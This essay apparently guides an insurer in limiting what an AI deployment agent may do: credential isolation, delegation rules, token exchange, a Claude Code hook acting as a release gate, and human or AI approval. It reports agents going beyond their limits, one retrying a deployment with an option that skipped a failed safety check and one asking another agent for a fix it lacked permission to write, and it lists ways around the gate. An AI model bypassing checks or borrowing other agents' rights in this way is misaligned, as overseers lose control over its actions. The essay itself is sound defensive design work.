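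A program on a cloud machine can often fetch that machine's credentials from an internal address called the metadata address. Companies can easily overlook this address, and an agent that can reach it may obtain a key that nobody meant to give it. Claude Tag blocks the address even when an administrator has allowed every host. An insurer that builds its own sandbox has to block it too.

Network addresses are less useful for deciding which requests the production server should trust. Claude Tag's requests come from an address range that Anthropic shares across its services, so a server that trusted the range alone would also trust requests from other companies' agents.

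### Testing the separation

To test the whole arrangement, a company can list every way the general assistant could reach a production credential, including ways to use one without seeing it, and then try each. Someone should make the attempts from the assistant's own environment, since an administrator's computer has different access, and should use a dummy credential wherever success would do harm. The insurer's list might look like this:

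| Path | What closes it | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's environment variables and files | Keeping production credentials out of its sandbox | Search the sandbox for the dummy credential |
| Code it can read | Removing keys and password files from repositories | Scan every repository open to the assistant |
| A pipeline job it writes | Requiring a reviewer before a job gets production secrets | Propose a job that asks for the dummy secret |
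| A short-lived token | Cloud conditions that name the production environment | Request a token from an ordinary job |
| The assistant's own proxy | Having no rule there for the production server | Call the production status tool from an ordinary channel |
| The metadata address | A network block | Request it from the sandbox |
| An engineer's computer | Keeping the assistant's commands away from saved logins | Ask the assistant to read a dummy login file |
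| Another agent | Limits on which agents it may message, and for what | Ask each of them for a production change |

An assistant that writes code can usually propose changes to pipeline files, so the pipeline path needs attention. According to GitHub's *Using environments for deployment*, a job that needs the production environment's secrets gets them only after a required reviewer approves. The reviewer has to read what the job does, because it can print the secrets once it has them. Administrators can bypass the rule by default, so the insurer should turn that option off. GitHub allows up to six reviewers or teams, but only one of them has to approve (*Deployments and environments*).

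An administrator can accidentally give the assistant access to production through the assistant's own proxy. In Claude Tag, the first credential an administrator adds for a service from the main connectors screen works in every channel as soon as they save it. If Petrie tested a connection to the production server there, colleagues in claims handling could immediately call the server through the assistant.

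An assistant such as Claude Code may run on an engineer's computer where cloud logins are saved. By default, its sandbox lets commands read most of the machine, including the files where those logins are usually stored. Anthropic's sample settings for regulated companies block these files, but the sandbox covers only the shell commands that the agent runs, and engineers can exempt commands from it in their own settings. The insurer should therefore keep standing production logins off these computers.

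The access an agent gets through other agents is the hardest to list. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that an agent's boundary has to include its access to other agents. After a model upgrade, Anthropic's incident-response agent for the first time asked another agent, over Slack, for a code fix that it had no permission to write itself. A human reviewer checked the fix before it went further.

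At the insurer, the general assistant is meant to message the deployment agent, so the test should check whether the agent accepts anything from it other than a release request. The assistant should ask for the production token, which an agent behind a proxy cannot reveal, and for an operation outside the three tools. Petrie should then search the registry for other agents with production rights and repeat both requests with each one that accepts messages from the assistant.

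## Whose authority a request carries

When the general assistant passes on Ruth Adler's request to release version 4f2c9e1, a program on the receiving side has to decide whether her request justifies the deployment agent using rights she lacks, and a valid credential is not enough to decide this.

Whose authority a request carries depends on three sets of permissions. U is everything the requesting person may do. C is the agent's authorization ceiling, the most it may do for someone else, regardless of that person's own permissions. A is what the agent may do with its own account. The sign ∩ between two sets means that an action must be in both.

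### Four rules

Under the simplest rule, the agent acts as the user and may do anything in U. AWS reportedly gave Kiro its engineer's permissions this way before the December 2025 outage. Claude Tag follows the rule in one-to-one direct messages, where it works through the tools connected to the person's own account. It can also use those connections in a shared channel for a task the person requested, but it asks that person first, and nobody else in the thread can use them.

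When an agent acts as the user, the system that receives the call cannot tell that an agent made it. Strata, which makes identity software, notes that Claude's standard login token names only the user, so Strata's gateway cannot distinguish Claude from the person it is acting for. agentgateway's *Cross App Access (ID-JAG)* describes a newer login method in which a gateway can call another application as the signed-in employee without a second login.

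Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two reasons for not building shared channels on this rule. First, agents schedule work for later and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. Second, when three engineers and a product manager are debugging in one channel, no single person's permissions are always the right ones.

HashiCorp's Vault uses delegation under a ceiling. When an agent requests a secret on someone's behalf, Vault separately checks that the person's own policies (U) and the agent's ceiling (C) both allow the request. The ceiling can remove permissions but never add any, so the agent's permissions are U ∩ C. HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault* describes a further limit for each session, carried in the token that the agent presents. If a developer can read forty secrets and the agent's ceiling covers ten of them, the token might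 restrict a session to one of those ten.

Vault also adds a default ceiling to every agent unless an administrator opts out. The ceiling prevents an agent working for Joan Petrie, who can edit the agent's record, from using her permissions to loosen its own limits.

The ceiling applies only when the agent acts for someone else. HashiCorp's *What is agentic IAM?* explains that when an agent acts under its own identity, Vault instead checks the agent's baseline policies and the limits in its token. The insurer's deployment agent releases software with its own credentials, so the ceiling wouldn't apply during a release, and Petrie would have to keep the baseline policies as narrow as the ceiling.

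An agent that acts as itself may take any action in A for anyone who can reach it. Claude Tag works this way in channels. An administrator gives Claude its own account in each connected system and decides which of these accounts each channel can use. Anthropic writes that what Claude can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked". If the channel's settings give Claude access to a code repository, a member who cannot open the repository can still have Claude read it.

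This keeps personal logins out of the accounts that a channel shares, so colleagues cannot use those accounts to get at someone's private documents. It also lets an administrator end the agent's access everywhere at once by revoking its identity, without searching through dozens of employee accounts.

Anthropic has said it plans to add a check on the requester for companies with complex clearance rules. Claude could then take only the actions allowed by both the channel's settings (A) and the requester's own permissions (U), or A ∩ U.

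### The same request from three people

Suppose Adler, Karl Lindqvist and a finance analyst each ask for version 4f2c9e1 to go live. Adler may edit the portal's code but not the live system. Lindqvist, the release manager, keeps production rights to the portal and the payments system for emergencies. The analyst uses the general assistant every day and isn't involved with the portal. C and A both cover the five tools in the agent's registry record. The table leaves out the release gate to show what each rule would permit without it.

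| Rule | Adler | Lindqvist | Finance analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as the user (U) | Refused | Allowed, along with changes to the payments system | Refused |
| Delegation under a ceiling (U ∩ C) | Refused | Allowed, for the portal only | Refused |
| Act as itself (A) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Act as itself, with a check on the requester (A ∩ U) | Refused | Allowed, for the portal only | Refused |

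Delegation under a ceiling and the check on the requester give the same answers here because C and A cover the same tools. Under a ceiling, the agent borrows Lindqvist's production rights, and it has none unless someone who holds such rights has made a request. With the check on the requester, A ∩ U, the agent uses its own account and only checks Lindqvist's rights.

Every rule that includes U blocks Adler's request, although the insurer set up the agent for requests like hers. The insurer could get her request through by giving her production rights, but then she and any tool running under her login could change the portal directly, without the agent or the release gate. The test also lets through some of the wrong people, such as a database administrator who has production rights to every system but has never worked on the portal.

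An agent that acts as itself has the opposite fault, because it would accept a release request from the analyst as readily as one from Adler. The release gate would still hold the release until Lindqvist approved it, and Lindqvist might notice that the request came from finance. But the gate doesn't hold rollbacks, which are approved in advance, so anyone able to reach the agent could use a rollback to take a working version of the portal out of service.

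### Objections to Claude Tag's model

Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, gives almost the same example, in which a product manager triggers a deployment rollback they could not have run alone. Borah calls this authorization laundering and recommends checking that the requester's own permissions cover the action. Borah also notes that adding someone to a Slack channel now gives them access to whatever Claude can reach there, although people usually join channels to follow a conversation.

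Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* accepts that an agent needs its own identity but objects that Anthropic encourages broad, lasting permissions. Borah works for Akto, a security company, and Curity sells identity software, so both have a commercial reason to point out the gap. Anthropic's guidance supports them only in part. Anthropic writes that the teams that get the most out of Claude grant it generous access from the start and reduce it later, but it advises beginning with a baseline in a few channels, reading the audit trail and then extending access one grant at a time.

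Anthropic offers two partial remedies. An administrator can limit a channel's access to what its least-privileged member is allowed, which at the insurer would prevent releases from any channel the analyst belongs to. On the Enterprise plan, administrators can also restrict by role who may use Claude in Slack. This is close to what the insurer needs but too coarse, because anyone allowed to ask Claude for a chart can also ask it for a rollback.

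The role restriction also has gaps. Anthropic's built-in roles always grant access, so the restriction excludes only people whose custom roles don't. It also covers only messages that people send themselves. Claude can still reply when an app or automated workflow mentions it in a post, so an excluded employee who can trigger such a workflow may be able to get around the restriction.

The planned check on the requester has probably not shipped. Borah described it as announced but unavailable in August 2026. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) had no entry for it up to November 12. At the start of December, the company's documentation still described access that does not depend on who asks. A release note of November 5 mentions "additional access controls" for Enterprise customers without describing them, so some version of the check may exist for those customers.

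Adler would gain nothing from it anyway. If the check is based on her permissions in the production system, the agent will refuse her request.

### The right to request

Neither Adler nor the analyst may carry out a release of the claims portal, so the insurer cannot use production rights to determine which of them may request one. It has to record the right to request as a separate permission, which Adler has and the analyst does not.

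Other designs separate these permissions to some degree. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes SAGA, a system that distinguishes permission to contact an agent from authorization of the requests that follow. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for calls between agents, gives each agent that can receive calls a policy that sets who may call it and on whose behalf.

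For the insurer, the whole rule would be that the deployment agent carries out an action only if four conditions hold:

1. The program that sent the request is on the list of permitted callers and has proved its identity with its own credential.
2. The person behind the request has the right to request this action for this application, and a signed token ties that person to the request.
3. The action is within the agent's own rights.
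4. The approval policy for the action is satisfied.

R is the set of actions that this person may request through this caller. The agent may act within A ∩ R, provided that any approval the policy requires is on record.

Adler's request now passes the second condition and waits for Lindqvist's approval. The analyst's and the database administrator's requests fail that condition before anyone has to read a ticket. If Lindqvist requests a release, someone else should approve it to maintain separation of duties.

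Borah objects that Adler still causes a change she could not make herself. But someone at the insurer has decided that she may ask, and Lindqvist has to agree each time. For a rollback, nobody else has to agree at the time, so the main check on the requester is the right to request. The insurer should give that right to the engineers on call for the portal, not to the whole development team.

A program may also need the right to request changes. The script that monitors the portal's error rate doesn't act on anyone's behalf, so the second condition needs an exception for it. The insurer can list the script as a caller that may request only a return to the previous version.

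The list of people would soon be out of date if it were written by hand. The insurer could instead use the membership of the group that maintains the portal's repository. A developer who moved to another project would then lose the right to request changes along with the right to edit the code.

An ordinary program should apply the rule before the deployment agent's model reads the request. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is only text, which a model can ignore. The model may still be useful as a second opinion. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents in a long chain can pass a request along without thought as long as it breaks no hard rule, and they want agents to question ambiguous requests. The insurer could let the model turn down a request that looks odd, such as one for a version from two months ago, but it should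 never let the model accept a request that fails the rule.

### How the request travels

The deployment agent has to verify that the request comes from Adler. If the assistant wrote "Ruth Adler asks for this release", the agent would have to rely on the assistant's statement, and an assistant that had misread a conversation could write the wrong name. The insurer can combine two existing standards to send the request with proof of whose authority it carries.

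The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a common interface through which agents from different vendors find and message each other. OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program limited access on a person's behalf. An extension of OAuth called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next system. At the insurer, the two would work together like this:

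1. Adler signs in, and the company's login server gives the assistant a token that names her.
2. The assistant reads the deployment agent's A2A card, a description of its address, its skills and the login methods it accepts.
3. The assistant sends the login server Adler's token and its own, and asks for a new token addressed to the deployment agent.
4. The login server checks that the assistant may act for Adler and issues the new token.
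5. The assistant sends the deployment agent a message with the application, the version and the ticket number. The token travels in the header of the web request, outside the text that the model reads.
6. The service that receives requests checks the token, compares it with the message and applies the insurer's rule. It then opens a task, which the assistant can follow until the release succeeds or fails.

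The contents of the new token might look like this constructed example:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.insurer.example",
  "aud": "deployment-agent.insurer.example",
  "sub": "ruth.adler",
  "act": { "sub": "general-assistant" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "release_request",
      "application": "claims-portal",
      "version": "4f2c9e1",
      "ticket": "CHG-2291"
    }
  ],
  "iat": 1796460000,
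  "exp": 1796460300
}
```

The "iss" entry identifies the login server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the only system that should accept it. The subject, "sub", is the person the agent acts for, and "act" is the agent itself. Without "act", the assistant would be impersonating Adler, and the deployment agent could not tell whether she or the assistant had called it. The last two entries are the issue and expiry times, which are five minutes apart.

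The "authorization_details" block limits the token to one request, so an assistant holding the token could not use it to ask for a different version. The block comes from another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which HashiCorp uses to limit individual requests in Vault. Vault lets an administrator make the block optional for an agent, but it should stay compulsory for an agent with production rights.

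Some products do not supply a token like this. If the insurer used Claude Tag as its general assistant, the deployment agent would receive a token that identifies the Slack channel and the agent assigned to it. Anthropic's *Identity token reference* confirms that the token carries "no claims about the person behind the request". Claude also reuses each token for about five minutes when it sends requests to the same gateway. The token therefore shows which agent is calling, but not which release anyone asked for.

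With such an assistant, the insurer could grant the right to request only to a channel. It could set up a private channel for the people who may request releases of the portal and accept only tokens that name that channel's agent. Anyone in the channel could then request a release, as Borah warns, so somebody would have to manage its membership as carefully as any other access list. If anyone deleted and recreated the channel, the insurer would also have to update the rule, because the new channel gets a new agent.

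In either case, Adler's token lasts only five minutes, but Lindqvist may not read the ticket until the afternoon. Zhou and Zhang note that by the time a delayed operation runs, the conditions under which someone authorized it may no longer hold. The receiving service should store the verified request when it arrives and, just before the release, check again that Adler has the right to request it. If she has left the project by then, the agent should stop.

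Adler's name also stops at the deployment agent, because the agent logs in to the production server with its own account. Ping Identity describes a similar gap in its own design, where each program in the chain adds its identifier to the token, but the last one typically reaches the target system with an ordinary key, token or service account. The production server's log will therefore show only the deployment agent, and the insurer has to use other records to connect that entry to Adler.

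### Narrowing authority at each step

If the deployment agent hands part of its work to a third agent that reads test results, token exchange can record the handoff. Adler remains the subject, the testing agent becomes the current actor, and the deployment agent and the assistant appear as earlier actors nested inside it. But RFC 8693 requires the receiving system to leave earlier actors out of its access decisions.

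Adding names to a token doesn't reduce what it permits. If the assistant's original token allowed edits to every portal repository, the testing agent's token could allow the same edits with two more names attached. A program may ask for fewer permissions at each exchange, and the login server may enforce this, but the standard requires neither. Muruaga makes this criticism of current delegation methods generally, since an attacker may get in at any step and permissions ought to shrink at each one.

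Muruaga's proposal is to have a gateway outside the agents compute the reduction. The scope S of an agent at step i is

S(i) = S(i−1) ⊓ role(i)

where role(i) is the most that this agent's job requires. The sign ⊓ keeps only the resources, types of action and classes of data that both scopes allow, and it combines their lists of forbidden combinations. An agent can therefore lose permissions and gain prohibitions, but never the reverse. Adler's scope might include editing code, reading test results and requesting releases. Since the testing agent's role covers only reading test results, that is all it receives.

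The gateway also keeps a budget for the whole chain, including limits on the number of handovers and irreversible effects. Each agent gets only what earlier agents have left unused. Otherwise, each new agent could start with a full budget, and a chain of ten could do ten times the damage. Muruaga proves from these rules that no agent in the chain can reach more than the agent before it.

Other designs narrow the authority in the token itself. Zhou and Zhang describe AIP, which uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to particular calls, and CAPMAS, which uses macaroons, tokens whose holder can add restrictions but not remove them. CAPMAS selects the initial scope by matching its meaning to the task. If that scope is too broad, the cryptography does not correct it. TrueFoundry's gateway exchanges the token at every step for a narrower one meant only for the next agent.

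Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue against relying on fixed tokens to show whose authority a request carries. Their system keeps a live graph of who has delegated what to whom. An agent may use a resource only if a chain of delegations leads back to a person who may use it, and only while the agent has an active session in the right part of the organization. A delegation can expire after an hour or allow a fixed number of handovers. When somebody withdraws a delegation, the agent loses access at the next check, whereas a token usually works until it expires. But every check depends on the central service that holds the graph, so a fault there could stop every agent.

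None of these designs can authorize a release for Adler by narrowing alone, because they start with the person's permissions and remove some, and hers never included making a release. In Ibrahim and Li's scheme, the chain would have to begin with someone who may change the live portal. The insurer can still narrow the right Adler does pass on, which is her right to request, and end that chain at the deployment agent. The deployment agent then acts on its own rights, and any rights it passes to the testing agent should be a narrowed part of those.

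Muruaga ran 99 scenarios, 23 positive and 76 negative, with chains of two to eight steps, and the system gave the expected answer in all of them. Since Muruaga both wrote the program and designed the evaluation, the results mainly confirm that the program follows its own rules. They are weaker evidence about narrowing than the headline figures suggest.

The larger tests measured other parts of the system. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, Muruaga inserted an attacker's tool call into 609 combinations of task and attack to simulate a complete takeover of the model. The attack success rate fell from 75–100% to zero for data theft, and from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive acts. Muruaga credits the first result to the ban on certain combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider. The second came from comparing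 each action with the user's declared task.

Those checks also reduced the share of users' legitimate tasks that the agent completed. Across 949 combinations, the share fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strictest settings and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person granting approvals. The authorization check added less than a millisecond in nearly all cases, excluding network delays.

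The protection was also weak in InjecAgent, another benchmark, where 60.4% of attacks meant to cause direct harm still succeeded because each needed only one action within the agent's scope. A request to release the wrong version of the portal would be the same kind of attack. Scope alone cannot stop it, so the insurer has to check the version number itself.

### Standards for agent identity

The finished standards mostly predate agents that call other agents. RFC 8693 provides the entry for the acting party, and Rich Authorization Requests (2023) provides the detailed limits. According to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), the standards have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across token types or to mark what kind of actor it is. They also lack a way for a login server and the system receiving its tokens to tell each other which of these features they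 support. Two products can both follow RFC 8693 and still describe the same delegation chain differently.

McGuinness submitted the proposal as an individual draft, so it is not an IETF standard. The April 2026 version was due to expire on October 29. WIMSE, an IETF working group on the identity of running programs, has also drafted an identifier format, which Anthropic already uses to name agents in Claude Tag's tokens.

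In February 2026, the cybersecurity center of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, with comments open until April 2. A concept paper proposes a project for comment and sets no requirements.

The insurer can avoid much of this uncertainty because it controls both agents and the login server between them. It can choose one token format and reject all others. If an outside supplier's agent needs to request a release, the two companies will have to agree on what "act" contains and which company's login server the deployment agent should trust.

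## How a release is approved

Ruth Adler's request has passed the insurer's check on who may ask, and version 4f2c9e1 now needs Karl Lindqvist's approval. The approval policy has to specify which actions need consent, who may give it, what that person consents to, how long the consent lasts and what happens if the check breaks. A rule such as "ask the release manager before going live" specifies only the first two.

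Anthropic has published the script for the release gate in its insurance example. The script is a hook, which Claude Code runs just before the agent uses a tool. A hook can allow the call, block it, or pause it and prompt the person running the session to confirm. Lindqvist isn't running the session and wouldn't see that prompt, so for production the script checks the ticket system for the release manager's approval and blocks the release until it finds it.

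### The gate, line by line

Claude Code starts the script whenever the agent calls a tool named "release", whichever server offers it. The script uses a small helper program to read the version and any ticket number the agent supplied, as well as the tool's full name, which includes the server's name. If the helper program is missing or fails, the script blocks the release with a message to tell the platform team.

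The next step depends on the server. On the development server, the script allows every release.

On the staging server, the script checks a variable in which GitHub's pipeline records the branch. If the branch is main, the script allows the release, because a colleague approved the change before it reached that branch. Otherwise, it asks the person at the keyboard for approval, with the warning "Approve only if you own this release." Nobody can answer in an unattended run, so Claude Code refuses the call.

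On the production server, the script first checks the format of the inputs. The ticket number must be "CHG-" followed by digits, and the version must be 7 to 40 characters long and contain only digits and the letters a to f. The script then fetches the ticket and checks whether its state is "approved" and its version is identical to the one the agent wants to release. If both are true, the script allows the call and gives the approver's name as the reason. Otherwise, it blocks the call.

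The last line blocks releases to any server the script doesn't recognize and prompts for a new rule. This prevents unchecked releases to new environments.

The table shows three attempts to put 4f2c9e1 into production. The ticket numbers are invented.

| What the agent sends | What the script finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4f2c9e1 and no ticket | No ticket number in the right format | Blocked, with instructions for opening a ticket |
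| 4f2c9e1 and CHG-2278, which Lindqvist approved for version 8c41d07 | An approved ticket for a different version | Blocked, because CHG-2278 does not cover 4f2c9e1 |
| 4f2c9e1 and CHG-2291, which Lindqvist approved for 4f2c9e1 | An approved ticket for this version | Allowed |

Without the version test, the agent could use any old approved ticket to release anything.

Claude Code shows the reason for a block to the agent, not to a person, so the script's message gives the agent the steps for getting approval: open a ticket for this version, wait for the release manager, then call the tool again with the ticket number. The deployment agent can pass this on to the general assistant, which can tell Adler. An agent that learns only that a call failed may look for a way around the block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example, adapted from the company's incident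 log, in which an agent's deployment command failed a safety check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

If the ticket system is down, the script finds no approved ticket, so it blocks the release and reports that the ticket is not approved. Blocking is the right decision, but the message can mislead. Adler might spend an hour asking Lindqvist for an approval that Lindqvist has already given.

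### When the gate breaks

A broken gate must block releases, or anyone could bypass it by breaking it. Claude Code's hooks have not always worked this way. According to Anthropic's older documentation, a hook blocked a call only if it exited with one particular error code. After any other error the call went ahead, so a typo in the hook's script could have let through a call that the hook was meant to block.

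The published gate sets an option that makes Claude Code block the release if the script cannot start, times out or exits with an unexpected code. The option requires Claude Code 2.1.295 or later, so the insurer should also set a minimum version.

A hook can also finish normally without returning a decision. Anthropic treats this as neither approval nor refusal, and Claude Code applies its ordinary permission rules. In production those rules still block the release, because Anthropic keeps the release tool off the allowlist. If someone later added the tool to the allowlist, a release would go through whenever the hook returned no decision.

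The drawback is that the insurer can't release a new version while the gate is broken. This delay is usually tolerable because the old version keeps serving customers. The agent can also still roll back a bad version, because the gate covers only the release tool.

### Ways around the gate

The gate works only if the agent cannot write to the records that the script reads. If the deployment agent could set a ticket to "approved", it could approve its own release. Its registry record therefore gives it a tool for reading tickets but none for changing them.

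The general assistant needs more access because it opens tickets for developers, but it must not be able to mark them as approved. It could also change the version on a ticket after Lindqvist has approved it, so the ticket system should cancel the approval whenever anyone edits the version.

The script accepts any approver name the ticket system returns. It doesn't check that the approver is a release manager or that someone else requested the release. The insurer has to enforce both rules in the ticket system.

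If the script sits in the project's own folder, an engineer can also edit it to allow every call, or switch off the project's hooks in local settings. In Anthropic's sample for regulated companies, the platform team installs the script in a folder that only administrators can write to, and central settings allow only company-approved hooks to run.

Anthropic admits three limits that remain:

- An engineer can set the branch variable by hand, and the staging gate then allows a release without asking. This does little harm, because the same engineer would have answered the prompt.
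- The script relies on server names, so a production server with a development name can still fool it. The sample settings don't prevent this, because they allow any server under the company's deployment address, whatever it is called.
- The script inherits the settings of the session that starts it. An engineer who changes those settings can change the script's answer, even for a production release.

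These limits exist because the script runs in a session that somebody else controls. The insurer can close the two serious ones by adding the second ticket check that Anthropic recommends, on the production server. A check there doesn't have to infer that the target is production, and an engineer's session settings don't affect it. The server should look up the ticket itself, with its own credential, instead of relying on the agent's report that the gate allowed the call. If the insurer can build only one check, it should build the server's. The hook would still be useful because it refuses the call early and gives the agent instructions.

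### What the approval covers and how long it lasts

Lindqvist approves one version, because an approval for "the claims portal release" would also cover anything a developer added afterward.

Even 4f2c9e1 is only a short form of the full identifier. There are about 268 million possible seven-character short forms, few enough for a computer to search, so someone with access to the repository could create a different change whose identifier begins with the same seven characters. Many tools would then reject the short form as ambiguous, but the insurer can avoid the problem by putting all 40 characters on the ticket. The agent would have to send the full identifier too, because the script compares the two texts exactly.

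The ticket should also name the version that Lindqvist expects to replace. Suppose Lindqvist approves 4f2c9e1 in the morning, when 8c41d07 is live, and an engineer releases an urgent security fix at noon. If 4f2c9e1 doesn't contain the fix, releasing it in the afternoon would remove the fix from the portal. Anthropic's script would allow this, because the version being released still matches the ticket. The production server could compare the live version with the one Lindqvist expected to replace and stop if they differed.

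The script doesn't limit how long an approval lasts. A ticket that Lindqvist approved in December would still work in March. The script also doesn't mark a ticket as used. If 4f2c9e1 failed and the agent rolled it back, the ticket would remain approved, and the agent could release the same version again without asking anyone.

The insurer should let an approval expire after about a day and have the production server close the ticket when a release begins. If the connection then fails partway through, the agent may not be able to tell whether the release happened. Zhou and Zhang warn that retrying at that point can repeat an operation that has already taken effect. Because the ticket is closed, the agent cannot retry without first finding out which version is live or asking a person.

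### Custodians that carry out only what a person approved

In Anthropic's design, approval is separate from the production credential. The ticket records Lindqvist's approval, but the credential works without it. An attacker who obtains a credential that the production server accepts, and finds a route that skips the ticket check, needs no approval.

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a protocol that joins the two. A custodian, a program separate from the agent, stores the credential in encrypted form and cannot unlock it alone. At the insurer, a release would work like this:

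1. The agent proposes an operation in a fixed format: release version 4f2c9e1 of the claims portal to production.
2. The custodian issues a fresh value that belongs to this request only.
3. Lindqvist reads the operation on a personal device and signs a grant. The signature covers the fresh value and a digital fingerprint of the operation, so it is invalid for any other version and for a second use.
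4. The grant also carries the key that unlocks the stored credential.
5. The custodian checks the signature, unlocks the credential, performs the release and returns only the result to the agent.

An agent compromised by a prompt injection can still propose a bad release, but it cannot carry one out or keep anything that would let it do so later. Yu and colleagues prove that the protocol has six of the seven security properties they define. The seventh, protection against an attacker who can read the custodian's memory during an approved operation, requires special hardware. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the time a person takes to answer.

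SUDP's designers also rated eleven approaches, and only SUDP fully met their test for tying an authorization to one specific operation. Since they designed the test too, this mainly shows that few other systems had the same aim. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, a looser design that also keeps reusable credentials away from the agent but authorizes a whole session instead of a single operation.

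A custodian cannot judge whether release 4f2c9e1 is any good, and the approval process depends on Lindqvist reading what appears on the screen. The process also makes rollback harder, because a rollback at three in the morning cannot wait for Lindqvist's signature. The insurer would need a separate credential that can only restore the previous version.

Yu and colleagues let the target system act as the custodian if it cooperates. A production server that holds the credential, checks the ticket and closes it after one use comes close to that design but lacks the cryptographic lock, so someone who takes over the server or the ticket system can still release anything. For the insurer, which runs both systems, this simpler version is probably enough.

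### The case for a named person

Lindqvist may know things that no test covers. If a storm hit the coast last night and thousands of customers are filing claims, Lindqvist can hold a good release until next week. A named person can also explain the decision afterward. Anthropic advises companies to fit agents around their existing systems for approving changes, partly because auditors and regulators already accept those systems.

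Separation of duties already rules Adler out as the approver. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the problem with asking an agent's user to judge whether each step is safe and foresee its consequences while also trying to get a task done. Adler wants her version live by the end of the day, while Lindqvist has no such stake in it.

Recent measurements give good reason to doubt that people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%)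 refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people protecting their own systems might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automated alternative. But other researchers have found similar behavior.

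Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and 107 of them answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves as more diligent than they are, so the true figures are probably worse.

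In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved 40% of the unwanted ones.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files.

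These results don't apply directly to a release manager. None of the studies covered people approving change tickets, and Lindqvist might see five tickets a day instead of a hundred prompts in the middle of other work. Anthropic's data suggest that the kind of request matters. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, and a ticket for a whole release is more like a plan. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

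Another reply is that experienced users supervise differently rather than stop supervising. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic found that these users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This is somewhat reassuring for coding, where a user can stop the agent halfway and undo the work. It is less reassuring for a release, which may reach customers before anyone can interrupt it.

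Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes unreliable after a certain number of requests. With that limit set at 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything, but only 42% did when the system forwarded 64% of the actions. When the system forwarded nearly every routine action, an attacker who hid one malicious request among 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. Turan assumed how the reviewer's reliability declines instead of measuring it, and the finding follows largely from that assumption. It is still a reason not to send Lindqvist every status check and rollback.

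The insurer should keep the tickets few and make each one easy to judge. A ticket should show what changes for customers, how the new version differs from the live one, and whether a rollback is safe. Test results should come directly from the build system, since the general assistant's summary may be wrong or repeat an attacker's words. The insurer could also occasionally slip in a test ticket with an obvious fault, much as Anthropic did with its testers, to see whether Lindqvist rejects it.

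### The case for a fixed rule

Fatigue can affect a human approver but not a fixed rule, and anyone can read the rule in advance. Anthropic's script uses one such rule for development releases and another for staging releases from the main branch. The Amazon pipelines that Liguori described go further, taking a change to production with no human decision after code review.

But a rule covers only the problems its author anticipated. The insurer could release small wording changes without Lindqvist's approval if the tests pass, and one of those changes might still give customers the wrong deadline for filing a claim.

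When people write rules, they also tend to commit to too little for the rules to be useful. In Yan's experiment, one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the action came up. They then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had set no rules. Yan assigned some of the rule-setting group separately instead of at random, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, an approval policy that consists mostly of "ask the release manager" leaves most decisions until a release is requested.

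A rule should name exact tools and servers, as Anthropic's script does. Yan built a program in which an AI model sorted tools into categories and applied the user's rules to each category. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Yan concluded that the sorting was not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

### The case for a second AI reviewer

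An AI reviewer can read every line of every change and keep up when agents write most of the code. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the human testers, and its success rate did not fall in long sessions.

This reviewer is the basis of auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a classifier checks actions in place of the user. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because an attacker's instructions usually arrive in them. An AI reviewer at the insurer should likewise read the code and the test results, but not the assistant's argument for the release.

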